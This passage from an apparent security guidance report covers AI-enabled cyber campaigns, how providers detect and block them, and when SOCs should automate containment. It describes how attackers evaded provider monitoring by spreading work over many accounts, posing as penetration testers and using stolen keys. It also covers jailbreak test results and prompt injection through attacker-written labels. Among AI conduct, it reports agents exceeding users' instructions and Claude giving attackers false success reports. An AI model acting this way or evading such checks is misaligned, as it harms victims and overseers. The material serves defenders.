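OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's automated screening. A fast classifier checks every conversation for cyber or biological topics. If it flags something, a second, specially trained model compares the answer with OpenAI's rules and blocks it if the risk is too high. In higher-risk uses, other classifiers look for warning patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes. If they find one, the system holds back the text until a separate check clears it.

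Suspension is OpenAI's strongest penalty. OpenAI can also watch an account more closely, restrict what the user can do, or ask the user to apply for vetted access. A business that offers OpenAI's models to its own users can attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

### Why a campaign is harder to recognise than one request

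A request to write ransomware is recognisably harmful on its own. But as Irregular points out, GTG-1002's campaign reached Anthropic as thousands of small, plausible security tasks, and the evidence of an attack was in how they fitted together.

Suppose each step an attacker takes is only 10% more common in attacks than in ordinary security work. One such step is almost no evidence of an attack. But a set of 50 independent steps is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as common in attacks as in ordinary work. If the attacker spreads the steps evenly over ten accounts that the provider can't link, each account shows only five steps, a set about 1.6 times as common in attacks.

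Even perfect linking would leave some cases unclear, because an authorised penetration tester takes much the same steps as an attacker. The tester has the target's consent, but a provider can rarely confirm that from the conversation. GTG-1002's operators exploited this by claiming to be testers.

To detect a campaign that lasts for weeks, a provider also has to keep records for weeks, which some business customers' contracts forbid. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its safety systems under such contracts judged each interaction individually, even though some serious risks show up only across several. It responded with Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns of misuse across related requests and send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without exposing the content. By November, OpenAI was telling customers with these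 contracts to check that the system was set up if they had trouble using its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model.

Anthropic initially required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic later said that companies with zero-retention policies could store the data on their own servers. Thirty days of records would cover less than a tenth of an intrusion as long as the 343-day one at OPM, unless the provider had some reason to keep earlier records.

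### How Anthropic found GTG-1002

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, told a U.S. House hearing in December 2025 that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. He said that the company was running several detection systems, including cyber classifiers and YARA rules, and that one of them triggered an immediate human investigation. YARA rules are written patterns that security teams use to recognise malicious material.

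The investigators then had to work out which accounts belonged together. The attackers had disguised where their connections came from and spread the work over many accounts, each handling parts of the attack on different targets. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It also shared technical indicators with other AI developers with which it had threat-sharing agreements, but did not publish the indicators.

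Anthropic could see some things a victim probably couldn't, such as when the operators were working. Graham said they kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and took Chinese national holidays off. This pattern would be harder to find in a victim's logs because an agent can keep working while its operator is away.

By the end of the investigation, up to 24 days after the first confirmed offensive activity, the attackers had broken into a handful of their roughly 30 targets. Banning the accounts couldn't undo the break-ins or take back the access that the attackers had apparently passed to other teams, who could carry on without Claude.

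Twenty-four days is much shorter than the OPM intrusion, but it is long for an attack this fast. In Anthropic's timed examples, Claude took only hours to exploit a weakness or take data from a database, so even a provider that detects a campaign unusually early may be too late for the first victims.

Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. This is fairly good evidence that a provider can notice a large, busy campaign, but weak evidence that it would notice a small or slow one. Anthropic also chose to publish this success, and outsiders can't tell how many campaigns it missed. It has since improved its cyber classifiers, and in November 2025 it was prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

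### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI strengthened several layers of safeguards before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to make a model give forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests (95% confidence interval 88.4–94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9–64.1%). The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a factor of five. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

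The test can't show what share of real attacks Astra would stop. The prompts came from AI attackers that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak its earlier models, which may exaggerate Astra's lead over Sol. Half of them, though, came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training. The test also left out the classifiers that protect the public version, so the full system should do better than the model alone. But real attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts can draw attention to an account, so refusals are more useful when another layer of defense counts them.

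The result also applies to only one model. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, refused 79.8% of the requests in the same test.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three other changes:

- **Context across conversations.** The safeguards take more account of what happened in other conversations, and OpenAI has widened the context that its monitoring covers for high-risk users.
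- **Stricter limits for risky accounts.** If OpenAI considers an account higher-risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests, including most of those that could serve either attack or defence.
- **Monitoring that can halt a task.** A separate system checks an agent's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end the task if it finds a serious problem.

The system that halts tasks looks mainly for agents that exceed their users' instructions, as OpenAI's own agents did at Hugging Face. If an agent does exactly what a criminal asks, OpenAI relies on the misuse screening to catch it. The halting system also runs alongside the agent, so harmful actions can happen before it steps in. Coverage depends on how a customer connects to the model. In some set-ups, OpenAI can check individual requests but can't join them into a complete run or pause the run automatically. OpenAI's *Safety overview*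 (2026) also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

OpenAI also had four outside organisations attack the safeguards, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found some that produced help with exploits, and it then added protections against them. Those searches had access to the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules, which real attackers can't see. OpenAI still thinks some broadly reusable jailbreaks probably exist for any such model, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive. That should be much more likely to stop casual criminals than well-funded intelligence services.

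### Vetted access and the cost to defenders

Safeguards against attackers also block defenders, who need many of the same techniques. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across leading models. Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when commercial models refused to analyse the commands used in an attack on the company.

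OpenAI's answer is Daybreak, a programme that loosens safeguards for users the company has vetted. According to the September system card, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under standard safeguards and 92% under those of the Daybreak Blue tier. Defenders use these exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous. For authorised simulated attacks, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

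Those figures don't describe what Blue members can get from Astra now. According to OpenAI's help page as of November 2026, access works like this:

| Access | Who can get it | Safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations and individuals | Standard, though some other models refuse less |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with few exceptions | Fewer refusals |

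A small security team with only Blue access may therefore get more help from GPT-6 Sol than from the stronger Astra models. OpenAI says it is working to extend Astra's looser settings to Blue members.

Vetting gives the provider evidence of who a user is and what work they do, which it can't get from a conversation. But a vetted account is more valuable to a thief. Individual Daybreak members must verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key, and OpenAI forbids all members from reselling access or passing it on to customers. OpenAI's threat model for Astra still includes attackers taking over trusted accounts.

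Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google also keep their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers. A company can also hire a security firm that has such access. OpenAI says that in its partner programme, the approved firm doesn't transfer its model access to the customer.

OpenAI warns that its safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no direct link to security. In ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review a paused task and continue. A task run through the API, the interface that companies build into their own software, stops without that option. A company that uses an agent for incident response should test for this in an exercise.

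### What providers cannot see

Providers can't monitor open-weight models that attackers run themselves. AISI estimates that the best of these were only 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber in July 2026, so a provider's safeguards delay the spread of an ability more than they prevent it. The FBI examined copies of ARTEX and found that attackers already favour models without observable guardrails.

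Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French-speaking activist used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to attack European political organisations for a month, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. In another, criminals used a victim's key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The activity appeared to come from the key's legitimate owner, who paid for it. Anthropic describes these cases as its most notable and novel, so a month may not be typical. But they show that, months after GTG-1002, monitoring could still miss an attack for weeks.

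Fraudulent resellers make tracing even harder, because they mix many people's requests and switch to a new stolen key when the old one runs out. Thieves can take these keys from any company that uses AI, so companies should protect them as carefully as their other production credentials. Buying discounted access from an unknown reseller is also risky. One group that Anthropic investigated sold what it called cheap access to Claude, but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials.

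If an attacker divides a campaign between several companies' models, each company sees only part of it. This has begun to happen. The French-speaking activist used different AI models to check findings, and a Russian-speaking group stole keys for several providers from one AI vendor. Agreements like the one under which Anthropic shared its GTG-1002 indicators help only after someone has noticed an attack from the part they can see.

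A provider sees a victim's network only through what the agent sends back to the model. That may include a target's name, a working password or the contents of a stolen file. The provider can't see what the attacker does by hand or what another team does with the access later. It may also be unable to tell whether the agent's reports are true. Claude, for example, reported false successes to GTG-1002's operators. The victim's logs can show what actually happened, so a provider and a victim can often establish more by combining their evidence.

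### What to assume, and what to ask a supplier

A security leader can reasonably assume that misusing the newest hosted models is harder, slower and riskier than it was in 2025. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the operations it reported in September. This is encouraging, but Anthropic can only report activity it detected.

Companies can't count on a warning from an AI provider. Suppose half of AI-run campaigns use a monitored model, providers detect half of those, and half of the detected cases lead to a warning before the theft. A victim would get a timely warning one time in eight. On these made-up but fairly generous figures, hearing nothing should reduce a company's estimated odds of being under attack by only about an eighth.

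Even a late warning can help a company protect whatever the intruder hasn't yet taken. The provider may have no relationship with the victim, so a company should publish a security contact and make sure someone reads the messages at weekends. A company that uses OpenAI's models can also have alerts about its own agents' behaviour sent straight to its SOC.

These questions are worth asking an AI supplier before signing a contract:

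- For the exact model and connection we will use, can you monitor a whole run, and can you halt it?
- How long do you keep our data? If you keep none, how do you link related requests?
- In your recent serious misuse cases, how long did it take from the first malicious request to suspension? The answer is more informative than a refusal rate.
- Who investigates a serious alert at night or at the weekend?
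- If someone steals our API key, how would you notice, and whom would you call?
- Do you warn organisations that turn up as targets, even if they aren't your customers?
- If your safeguards block our security team during an incident, how quickly can a person restore its access?

A company that may need vetted access should apply now, since approval isn't automatic and the company shouldn't have to wait for it during an incident. It should also check now whether its outside incident-response firm has such access, and what the firm would use if a provider cut it off.

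## Deciding how much detection and response to automate

A company should usually let software isolate a laptop or cut off a stolen login without human approval, and let people make any decision that could stop the business. For actions in between, the choice depends on how likely the alert is to be real and how much harm a delay or a mistake would cause.

### Joining weak signals across a campaign

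Suppose an intruder logs in with a contractor's password on Monday, reads a list of administrators on Thursday and copies files between two servers the following week. Staff do all of these things for innocent reasons. The events appear in different records, which different teams may manage, so nobody has much reason to worry unless someone looks at them together.

Considering an alert together with related events can greatly change the estimated chance that it is real. For example, an alert might have a 1% chance of being real on its own, and two other odd events might involve the same account. If each odd event is ten times as common in intrusions as in ordinary work, and the two are independent, the first raises the chance to about 9% and the second to about 50%.

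Detection gets harder as a campaign slows down. Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts, and in any week each of three odd events independently happens to 5% of them for innocent reasons. About one account a week will show all three events. Over ten weeks, about 650 accounts will show all three at some point. A SOC can investigate one account a week but not 650 in ten weeks, so an intruder can hide by taking the same steps more slowly.

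Links between events distinguish attacks from coincidences better than counts do. If someone steals a password from one machine and then uses it from there to log in to another, the two events are connected and occur in a set order, which is rare among coincidences. If only one in 100 of the coincidental matches had such a link, six or seven of the 650 accounts would remain. Checking every account for links is tedious for people, but software can do it every night.

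Software can still lose track of a campaign. If a company deletes login records after 90 days, it loses the records from the start of any longer campaign. An intruder who switches accounts can look like two unrelated people. A language model working on a long investigation may also lose an early detail when its framework summarises the log, as an attacking agent can. Keeping case notes in a database the model can search reduces that risk.

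Human defenders lose track of intruders too. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, describes SOCs that wipe the machine behind an alert without realising that the intruder has already moved to another one. Hutchins also argues that a defending AI has a harder job than an attacking one, which mostly has to check whether a step worked. The defending AI has to establish where the intruder is, what they have taken and whether containment worked, while keeping services running.

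### Why most alerts are false

Intrusions are so rare compared with ordinary activity that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 events in a million are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. It produces about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts are real.

Catching the last 1% of malicious events would barely change that share. Reducing false alarms changes it a lot:

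| False-alarm rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

If the million events are one day's activity and each alert takes ten minutes to check, the detector in the first row creates 168 hours of work a day, enough to occupy 21 analysts. A team of four could check about a fifth of the alerts. Hutchins says some companies make this worse by turning on every alert their products offer, and the resulting backlog gives an intruder plenty of time.

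An AI system that sorts alerts before people see them could help. If it passed on 95% of the real alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones, analysts would get about 59 alerts a day, and 16% of them would be real. The analysts could check all of them in ten hours.

The drawback is that the AI dismisses one true alert in 20. That may be acceptable if all ten malicious events come from one intrusion, since the SOC would still see most of them. But the mistakes may not be independent. In the tests by Balassone and colleagues, attackers who took over the defenders' management software looked like ordinary administrators. An AI that has learned to dismiss routine administration might dismiss all ten events for the same reason.

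The AI also reads text that the attacker can write. The FBI warned in December 2026 that attackers may add words such as "authorized" or "security-scan" to the label their software presents to a server. A system that relies on this label to sort alerts could close the alert about the attack.

### How well AI does SOC work

Many security teams already use AI, often without a policy. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 41% of organisations reported using generative AI for security tasks under strict policy and another 39% reported using it informally, with no policy. These figures measure adoption and don't show whether AI improved security.

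In September, Hutchins (MalwareTech) called AI-run SOCs an unproven answer to AI attackers, partly because so few attackers seemed to be using AI. The NCSC and the FBI have since reported waves of AI-assisted attacks, which weakens that reason. His doubt about AI-run SOCs is better supported, because noticing the attack early made little difference to the AI defenders in Balassone and colleagues' tests.

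A sensible approach is to use fixed rules or narrow trained agents for immediate containment, and language models to work out what happened. Dotterrer and colleagues report that agents trained by trial and error on simulated networks are good at quick tactical choices, such as which machine to contain or which firewall rule to adjust, but struggle with context and with networks unlike those they trained on. Hugging Face's use of a language model to investigate its July breach suggests that language models are better suited to handling context.

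AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, published with the NCSC, lists system hardening and threat detection among the areas where AI could help. Hardening is easier to automate safely, because a company can test a change on a copy before applying it to the live network.

A company that is considering an AI product should be suspicious of claims about "accuracy". When 99% of alerts are false, a tool that dismisses every alert is 99% accurate. Three other numbers are more informative:

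- the share of real incidents that the tool dismissed
- the share of the alerts it passed on that were real
- the time from the first alert to containment, with the tool and without it

The first of these, the miss rate, is hard to measure. If a tool catches all 30 of a company's past incidents, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. To bring that upper limit down to 1%, it would need to catch about 300 incidents without missing any. Few companies have records of 300 confirmed intrusions, so they have to add simulated ones, ideally from testers who didn't help set up the tool.

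### A rule for automating an action

A company should automate an action when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the alert is real, L is the extra loss from waiting for a person, and C is the cost of acting on a false alarm.

Suppose p is 1% and a delay would cost $500,000. The left-hand side is then $5,000.

| Action | Cost if the alert is false | Expected cost of acting wrongly | Automate at p = 1%? | Smallest p that justifies it |
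| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate a laptop | $200 | $198 | Yes | 0.04% |
| Stop a payment system | $2 million | $1.98 million | No | 80% |

So an alert that is almost certainly false can still justify isolating a laptop. At this p and L, any action that costs less than about $5,050 when wrong passes the test. If linked signals raise p to 50%, the limit rises to $500,000, which justifies stronger action.

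L covers only the loss from delay, so it depends on how fast the attacker moves and how fast the company responds. If an analyst always responds within five minutes, waiting usually adds little loss and there is less need to automate. Hutchins cites CrowdStrike's finding that in 2025 criminals took 29 minutes on average to get from a first foothold to another machine or higher privileges, and 27 seconds in the fastest case.

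The company has to both detect and contain the intruder in that time. Suppose checking an alert takes 20 minutes and getting approval to isolate the machine takes another 40. An AI that checks the alert in one minute cuts the total from 60 minutes to 41, which is still too slow to stop the average attacker in CrowdStrike's data. Approving the isolation in advance would cut the total to 20 minutes without any AI.

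An action that fails the rule during the day can pass it at night, when an alert may wait hours for an analyst. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has broken into a server, and isolating it wrongly would cost $20,000. The expected cost of automatic isolation is $18,000, because there is a 90% chance that the alert is false. If an analyst can look within minutes, the delay might cost $50,000 in a real break-in, so the expected benefit of automatic isolation is $5,000, which is less than the expected cost. If nobody will look until morning and the delay would cost $500,000, the expected benefit rises to $50,000, which is more than the expected cost. A company without a night shift therefore has more reason to automate than one with a fully staffed SOC.

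The rule can give the wrong answer when one intrusion sets off many alerts. Suppose a company gets 1,000 false alerts a day, and one day in ten an intruder sets off ten true ones. The chance that any single alert is real is about 0.1%, so the benefit of isolating a laptop appears to be $500, more than the $200 cost. But over ten days the company would isolate 10,000 laptops over false alerts, at a cost of $2 million, to prevent a single $500,000 loss. The rule counts that loss ten times, once for each true alert. The company should divide the loss by the number of alerts an intrusion sets off, or apply the rule to whole incidents.

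It should also reduce L if the action might not work. If isolating the machine stops only half the intruders because the others have already moved on, the benefit is half as large.

Finally, p is an estimate. A reported confidence of 90% would justify stopping the payment system, which requires only 80%. But if the system is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90%, stopping payments has an expected cost of $600,000 and an expected benefit of $350,000. Companies rarely have enough past cases of such unusual events to check confidence levels, so there is good reason to leave the most expensive actions to people even when the formula supports automating them.

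### Chismon's case for caution

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. His *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, September 2026) starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attackers get a clear signal of success when an exploit works or malware contacts its controller, and that automated tools do well with such signals. Defenders often have no equivalent, since a quiet network may be safe or may contain an undetected intruder. They also work on live systems, where a bad patch can take down remote access and a bad firewall rule can break part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action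 and answer for it.

AI also can't remove many of the obstacles to better defence. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, Heaton (2026) relays Chismon's examples, which include getting money to replace an old server and finding a time when staff can install patches. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that one person can deploy an attacking agent with little infrastructure, while a defending agent needs integration, validation and coordination across an organisation.

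The argument about success signals is strongest for fast, noisy attacks, because an intruder who wants to stay hidden for months also lacks a clear signal. Some defensive work does have one. After fixing a flaw, for example, a team can rerun the exploit to see whether it fails. The wider claim that AI favours attackers is disputed. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do.

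Chismon doesn't reject automation. The blog post recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and offers five tests for judging the risk of automating an action. A company could turn them into these questions:

- **Reach:** How many people and systems would the action affect?
- **Impact:** How badly would it affect them if the alert were false?
- **Criticality:** Does anything essential depend on those systems?
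- **Predictability:** Does the company know what the action will do, including to connected systems?
- **Reversibility:** How quickly and completely can someone undo it?

The first three help estimate C in the automation rule. Predictability shows how much to trust that estimate, and reversibility limits how long a mistake keeps costing money.

### Where the FBI's advice agrees

The FBI's December notice seems to conflict with Chismon's view that a person should weigh each action. It recommends that core containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, run automatically, with staff reviewing the activity afterwards.

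The two positions are compatible if a person weighs the decision in advance. Someone decides that a certain alert on an ordinary laptop justifies isolating it, signs off on that rule and is accountable for the results. Isolating one laptop also does well on all five of Chismon's tests. It affects one person, is easy to reverse and has fairly predictable effects.

Isolating a compromised machine automatically doesn't require an AI agent. Hutchins points out that almost every endpoint detection product can already isolate a machine and that credential theft alerts are rarely false alarms, so a fixed rule is enough. Chismon says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem. But the problem is much harder when an agent chooses among many possible actions than when one reliable alert triggers one fixed response.

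Alongside the advice on containment, Constantin reports that the FBI also recommends human approval for payments. This recommendation addresses a different risk, that attackers can hide instructions in the emails, invoices and other outside material that companies' AI tools read. The FBI says such tools must be unable to start payments, modify records or change system settings without human validation. It doesn't say who should decide whether to shut down a payment system during an attack, although the automation rule and Chismon's tests both suggest that a person should.

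The restriction applies to AI-run SOCs because an AI that investigates alerts reads attackers' emails, file names and web requests, which makes it the kind of tool the FBI describes. If it can also isolate machines or change firewall rules, an attacker might be able to trick it into doing so, or into failing to do so when it should. A company can follow both pieces of advice by letting a fixed rule trigger containment, while the AI only gathers evidence and proposes further steps.

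The NCSC is cautious about today's agents but plans to build better ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes a national system in which some agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend against attacks in real time. For now, Chismon advises organisations not to wait for agentic defence and to keep improving their security by traditional means.

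### Sorting common actions

This table is a reasonable starting point for most companies:

| Who decides | Action | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software acts; staff review later | Isolate one staff laptop | Affects one person and is easy to undo |
| Software acts; staff review later | End a user's sessions and lock the account | Cuts off the intruder at little cost |
| Software acts; staff review later | Quarantine a suspicious email | Staff can restore it, unlike a deleted one |
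| Software acts; staff review later | Collect logs, link alerts and draft a summary | Changes nothing on a live system |
| Software proposes; a person approves | Block addresses from a published list | Some may now belong to harmless services |
| Software proposes; a person approves | Disable an account that applications use | May break services in unexpected places |
| Software proposes; a person approves | Isolate a server that customers use | The cost of a mistake varies by server and by hour |
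| Software proposes; a person approves | Change a company-wide firewall rule | Wide reach and hard to predict |
| People only | Stop payments or production | A false alarm could cost more than the attack |
| People only | Wipe machines or delete data | Irreversible, and may destroy evidence |
| People only | Leave an intruder in place to watch them | OPM did this, and a second intruder got in meanwhile |
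| People only | Declare the incident over | A mistake leaves the intruder inside |

The software should have no permission to carry out actions in the last group. An intruder who takes over a security tool gains its permissions, as the attackers did in Balassone and colleagues' tests. A tool that can stop payments is therefore a much better target than one that can only isolate laptops.

Some machines will need exceptions to automated response. A laptop that controls factory equipment, for example, shouldn't be treated like one used for email. The list of exceptions should be short, because an intruder will be safest on the machines that automation doesn't cover.

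Automatic actions also need a limit, such as isolating 20 computers an hour before a person has to approve more. Otherwise one faulty update to a detection rule could disconnect the whole company. An attacker could also trigger the response deliberately, for example by entering wrong passwords until hundreds of accounts lock. The limit could slow the response to a fast-spreading attack, so someone has to be available at any hour to raise it. The company should also keep a few emergency accounts that the software cannot lock.

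Human approval is only useful if the person has time to think. An opinion piece on Sync NI describes a tired analyst approving the seventeenth alert of a shift as "a rubber stamp with a person attached". It recommends letting a small set of pre-authorised actions run at full speed and stopping everything else by default. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper focused on energy systems, also calls for explicit thresholds at which a human must step in, and records that let others audit what the system did.

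Zeltser suggests recording these decisions in a table with one row per workflow. A row for isolating laptops might contain:

- **Autonomy:** software isolates the laptop alone, but needs approval to wipe it
- **Accountable person:** the head of the SOC
- **Gate:** an analyst reviews each isolation within 15 minutes and can reverse it
- **Residual risk:** someone loses access during urgent work, with a limit of 20 isolations an hour
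- **Reevaluation trigger:** more than five wrong isolations in a week, a major change to the detection rules, or the row's expiry date in three months

The expiry date is useful because nobody has to notice a problem before the company reconsiders the decision.

### Signs that the automation is failing

Missed intrusions are the most dangerous failure and the hardest to see. In the earlier example, the AI dismisses about 950 alerts a day, including, on average, one real alert every two days. An analyst who rechecked 50 randomly chosen dismissed alerts a day would find a real one about once every 38 days. The company can measure the miss rate faster by planting simulated attacks, because it knows how many the system should catch.

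Other signs are easier to spot:

- **The same machine or credential keeps causing alerts after staff close the case.** The response may be removing symptoms while the intruder keeps a way back in.
- **Checking gets faster but containment doesn't.** The delay is probably in approvals or repairs, which more AI won't fix.
- **Analysts approve nearly everything within seconds.** The company can test this by planting a few requests that they should reject.
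- **Staff reverse many automatic actions, or none at all.** Many reversals suggest a bad rule, while none may mean that nobody is reviewing the actions.
- **Alerts drop suddenly without a known reason.** A sensor may have failed, or an intruder may have switched it off.
- **The AI's explanations mention events that aren't in the logs.** Analysts should then recheck its recent dismissals as well as the case in front of them.
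- **The list of exceptions keeps growing.** Staff may be working around a rule that causes too much disruption.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the NCSC's warning that people may miss problems when an agent acts faster than they can review. The agency also considers an agent unready for deployment if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*.

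CIR Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends an emergency shutdown for agents that behave unexpectedly. If the agent is part of the company's defences, the company also needs a plan for the hours after the shutdown, because an attacker may have caused the odd behaviour to get the defences switched off. The simplest plan is to keep the fixed containment rules on a separate system, so that staff can stop the AI while laptops with clear signs of credential theft still go offline automatically. The company should rehearse this at night, when the fewest people are available to take over.

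## Deciding whether the threat is strategic

AI-run attacks are already a strategic concern for an organisation that could not survive a few weeks' stoppage, that shares a critical supplier with the rest of its sector, or that is about to buy equipment it will keep for decades. For most others, they are so far a reason to do ordinary security work faster. Nearly all the evidence comes from fast, noisy attacks, so preparing for an agent that hides in a network for months means relying on a forecast.

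### Three tests for a board

A threat is strategic if the answer to at least one of these questions is yes:

- **Survival:** Could one attack, or several at once, cost more than the organisation can absorb?
- **Dependence:** Does the threat change which suppliers or systems the organisation can safely rely on?
- **Investment:** Does it change what the organisation should buy or build over several years?

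A rise in routine incidents doesn't pass any of these tests by itself. Suppose a company has 40 minor incidents a year, each costing $20,000. If AI doubles the number, the annual cost rises from $800,000 to $1.6 million, which the company can budget for. But suppose the company also faces a 1% chance each year of an attack that would bankrupt it. If AI doubles that chance too, the company's chance of going bankrupt over ten years rises from just under 10% to about 18%.

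The same attack can be strategic for one organisation and bearable for another. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The NCSC says the attack contributed to the UK economy growing by only 0.1% in the third quarter of that year. A small firm that sold most of its parts to Jaguar Land Rover could have gone out of business without any intruder entering its own network.

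Organisations also increasingly depend on AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. If staff can no longer do a job without an AI system, an attacker who disables the system stops the work.

A board can test an investment by checking whether it would decide differently if the threat were half as bad, or twice as bad, as it expects. A company should patch its internet-facing servers promptly in either case, but whether it should replace a factory's control system five years early might depend on the forecast.

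### The case that agents will match the best hacking groups

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expect what they call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. In Just Security, they define these as systems that run whole campaigns independently, at the level of the most sophisticated criminal groups and state hackers. To qualify, a system must be able to run an operation that now takes roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. They chose this threshold because it separates opportunistic attacks from sustained campaigns like the OPM breach.

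The article's best argument is that skilled operators are scarce even for a large state, and that AI agents could ease this shortage and let an attacker target a whole sector at the same time. It cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russia's cyber operations became much cruder within weeks of its invasion of Ukraine, as it ran out of prepared resources.

An intelligence agency with enough staff for 20 long campaigns a year could run 200 if AI agents took over 90% of the human work in each. A company that was 150th on the agency's list would then become a target. A company that has been safe mainly because it wasn't worth a skilled team's time would lose that protection.

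The researchers also expect agents to get better at hiding. An attacker could leave a small AI model on a compromised machine to read its files and send out only the valuable ones, which would give defenders less outgoing data to notice. Google's threat-intelligence team has reported early malware of this kind.

IAPS considers 2028–2030 a reasonable guess for when such systems will become feasible. It extends two trends, with doubling times of seven months for software tasks and eight months for cyber tasks, and assumes that progress continues and that the tests are good proxies for real operations.

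Newer figures give a similar range. Lyptus measured time horizons of 3.1 and 10.5 hours in February 2026. At AISI's two doubling rates, those horizons would reach 700 hours, or about four months of full-time work by one person, between mid-2028 and spring 2031. The calculation uses one person's hours because a time horizon measures serial work. METR warns against extrapolating to horizons of months, so these dates are only a rough check.

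The assumption about proxies is the weaker one, because the evidence covers some parts of the institute's definition much better than others:

| What the agent must do | Closest evidence by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Run a whole campaign without human direction | OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face; the Taiwan attack, where the human role is disputed |
| Defeat a well-defended network | Zero Energy, a hardened range with no response team |
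| Keep going for months | No published test or documented case |
| Get its own computing and money | Attackers have used stolen AI access to search for more, but no agent is known to have sustained itself this way |

Gaps in the evidence aren't a good reason for a board to dismiss the forecast. Just Security notes that leading models scored close to zero on Irregular's expert-level security challenges until mid-2025, then reached 60% by late that year. An ability missing from today's evidence could therefore appear within a single budget cycle. There is less reason to expect stealth to improve that quickly, since GPT-6 Astra did hardly better than its predecessor on Irregular's evasion tasks.

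The IAPS researchers also describe two less likely dangers. An agent might stray into systems connected to nuclear weapons and cause a crisis between states, or its operators might lose control of it. The Hugging Face intrusion makes loss of control easier to take seriously, although OpenAI could still shut its agents down. Preventing these dangers is mainly a job for governments and AI developers, and few companies would change their plans because of them.

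### The case that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks

Britain's NCSC expects AI to change the amount of hacking much more than its nature. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its Annual Review published on 3 November, the agency says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). He said the danger comes from weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long, and that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale, rather than from new kinds of attack.

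The evidence on how attackers get in supports this. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to 31 August 2026 started through a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a remote service. Even state-linked hacks often used flaws that had an available patch, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

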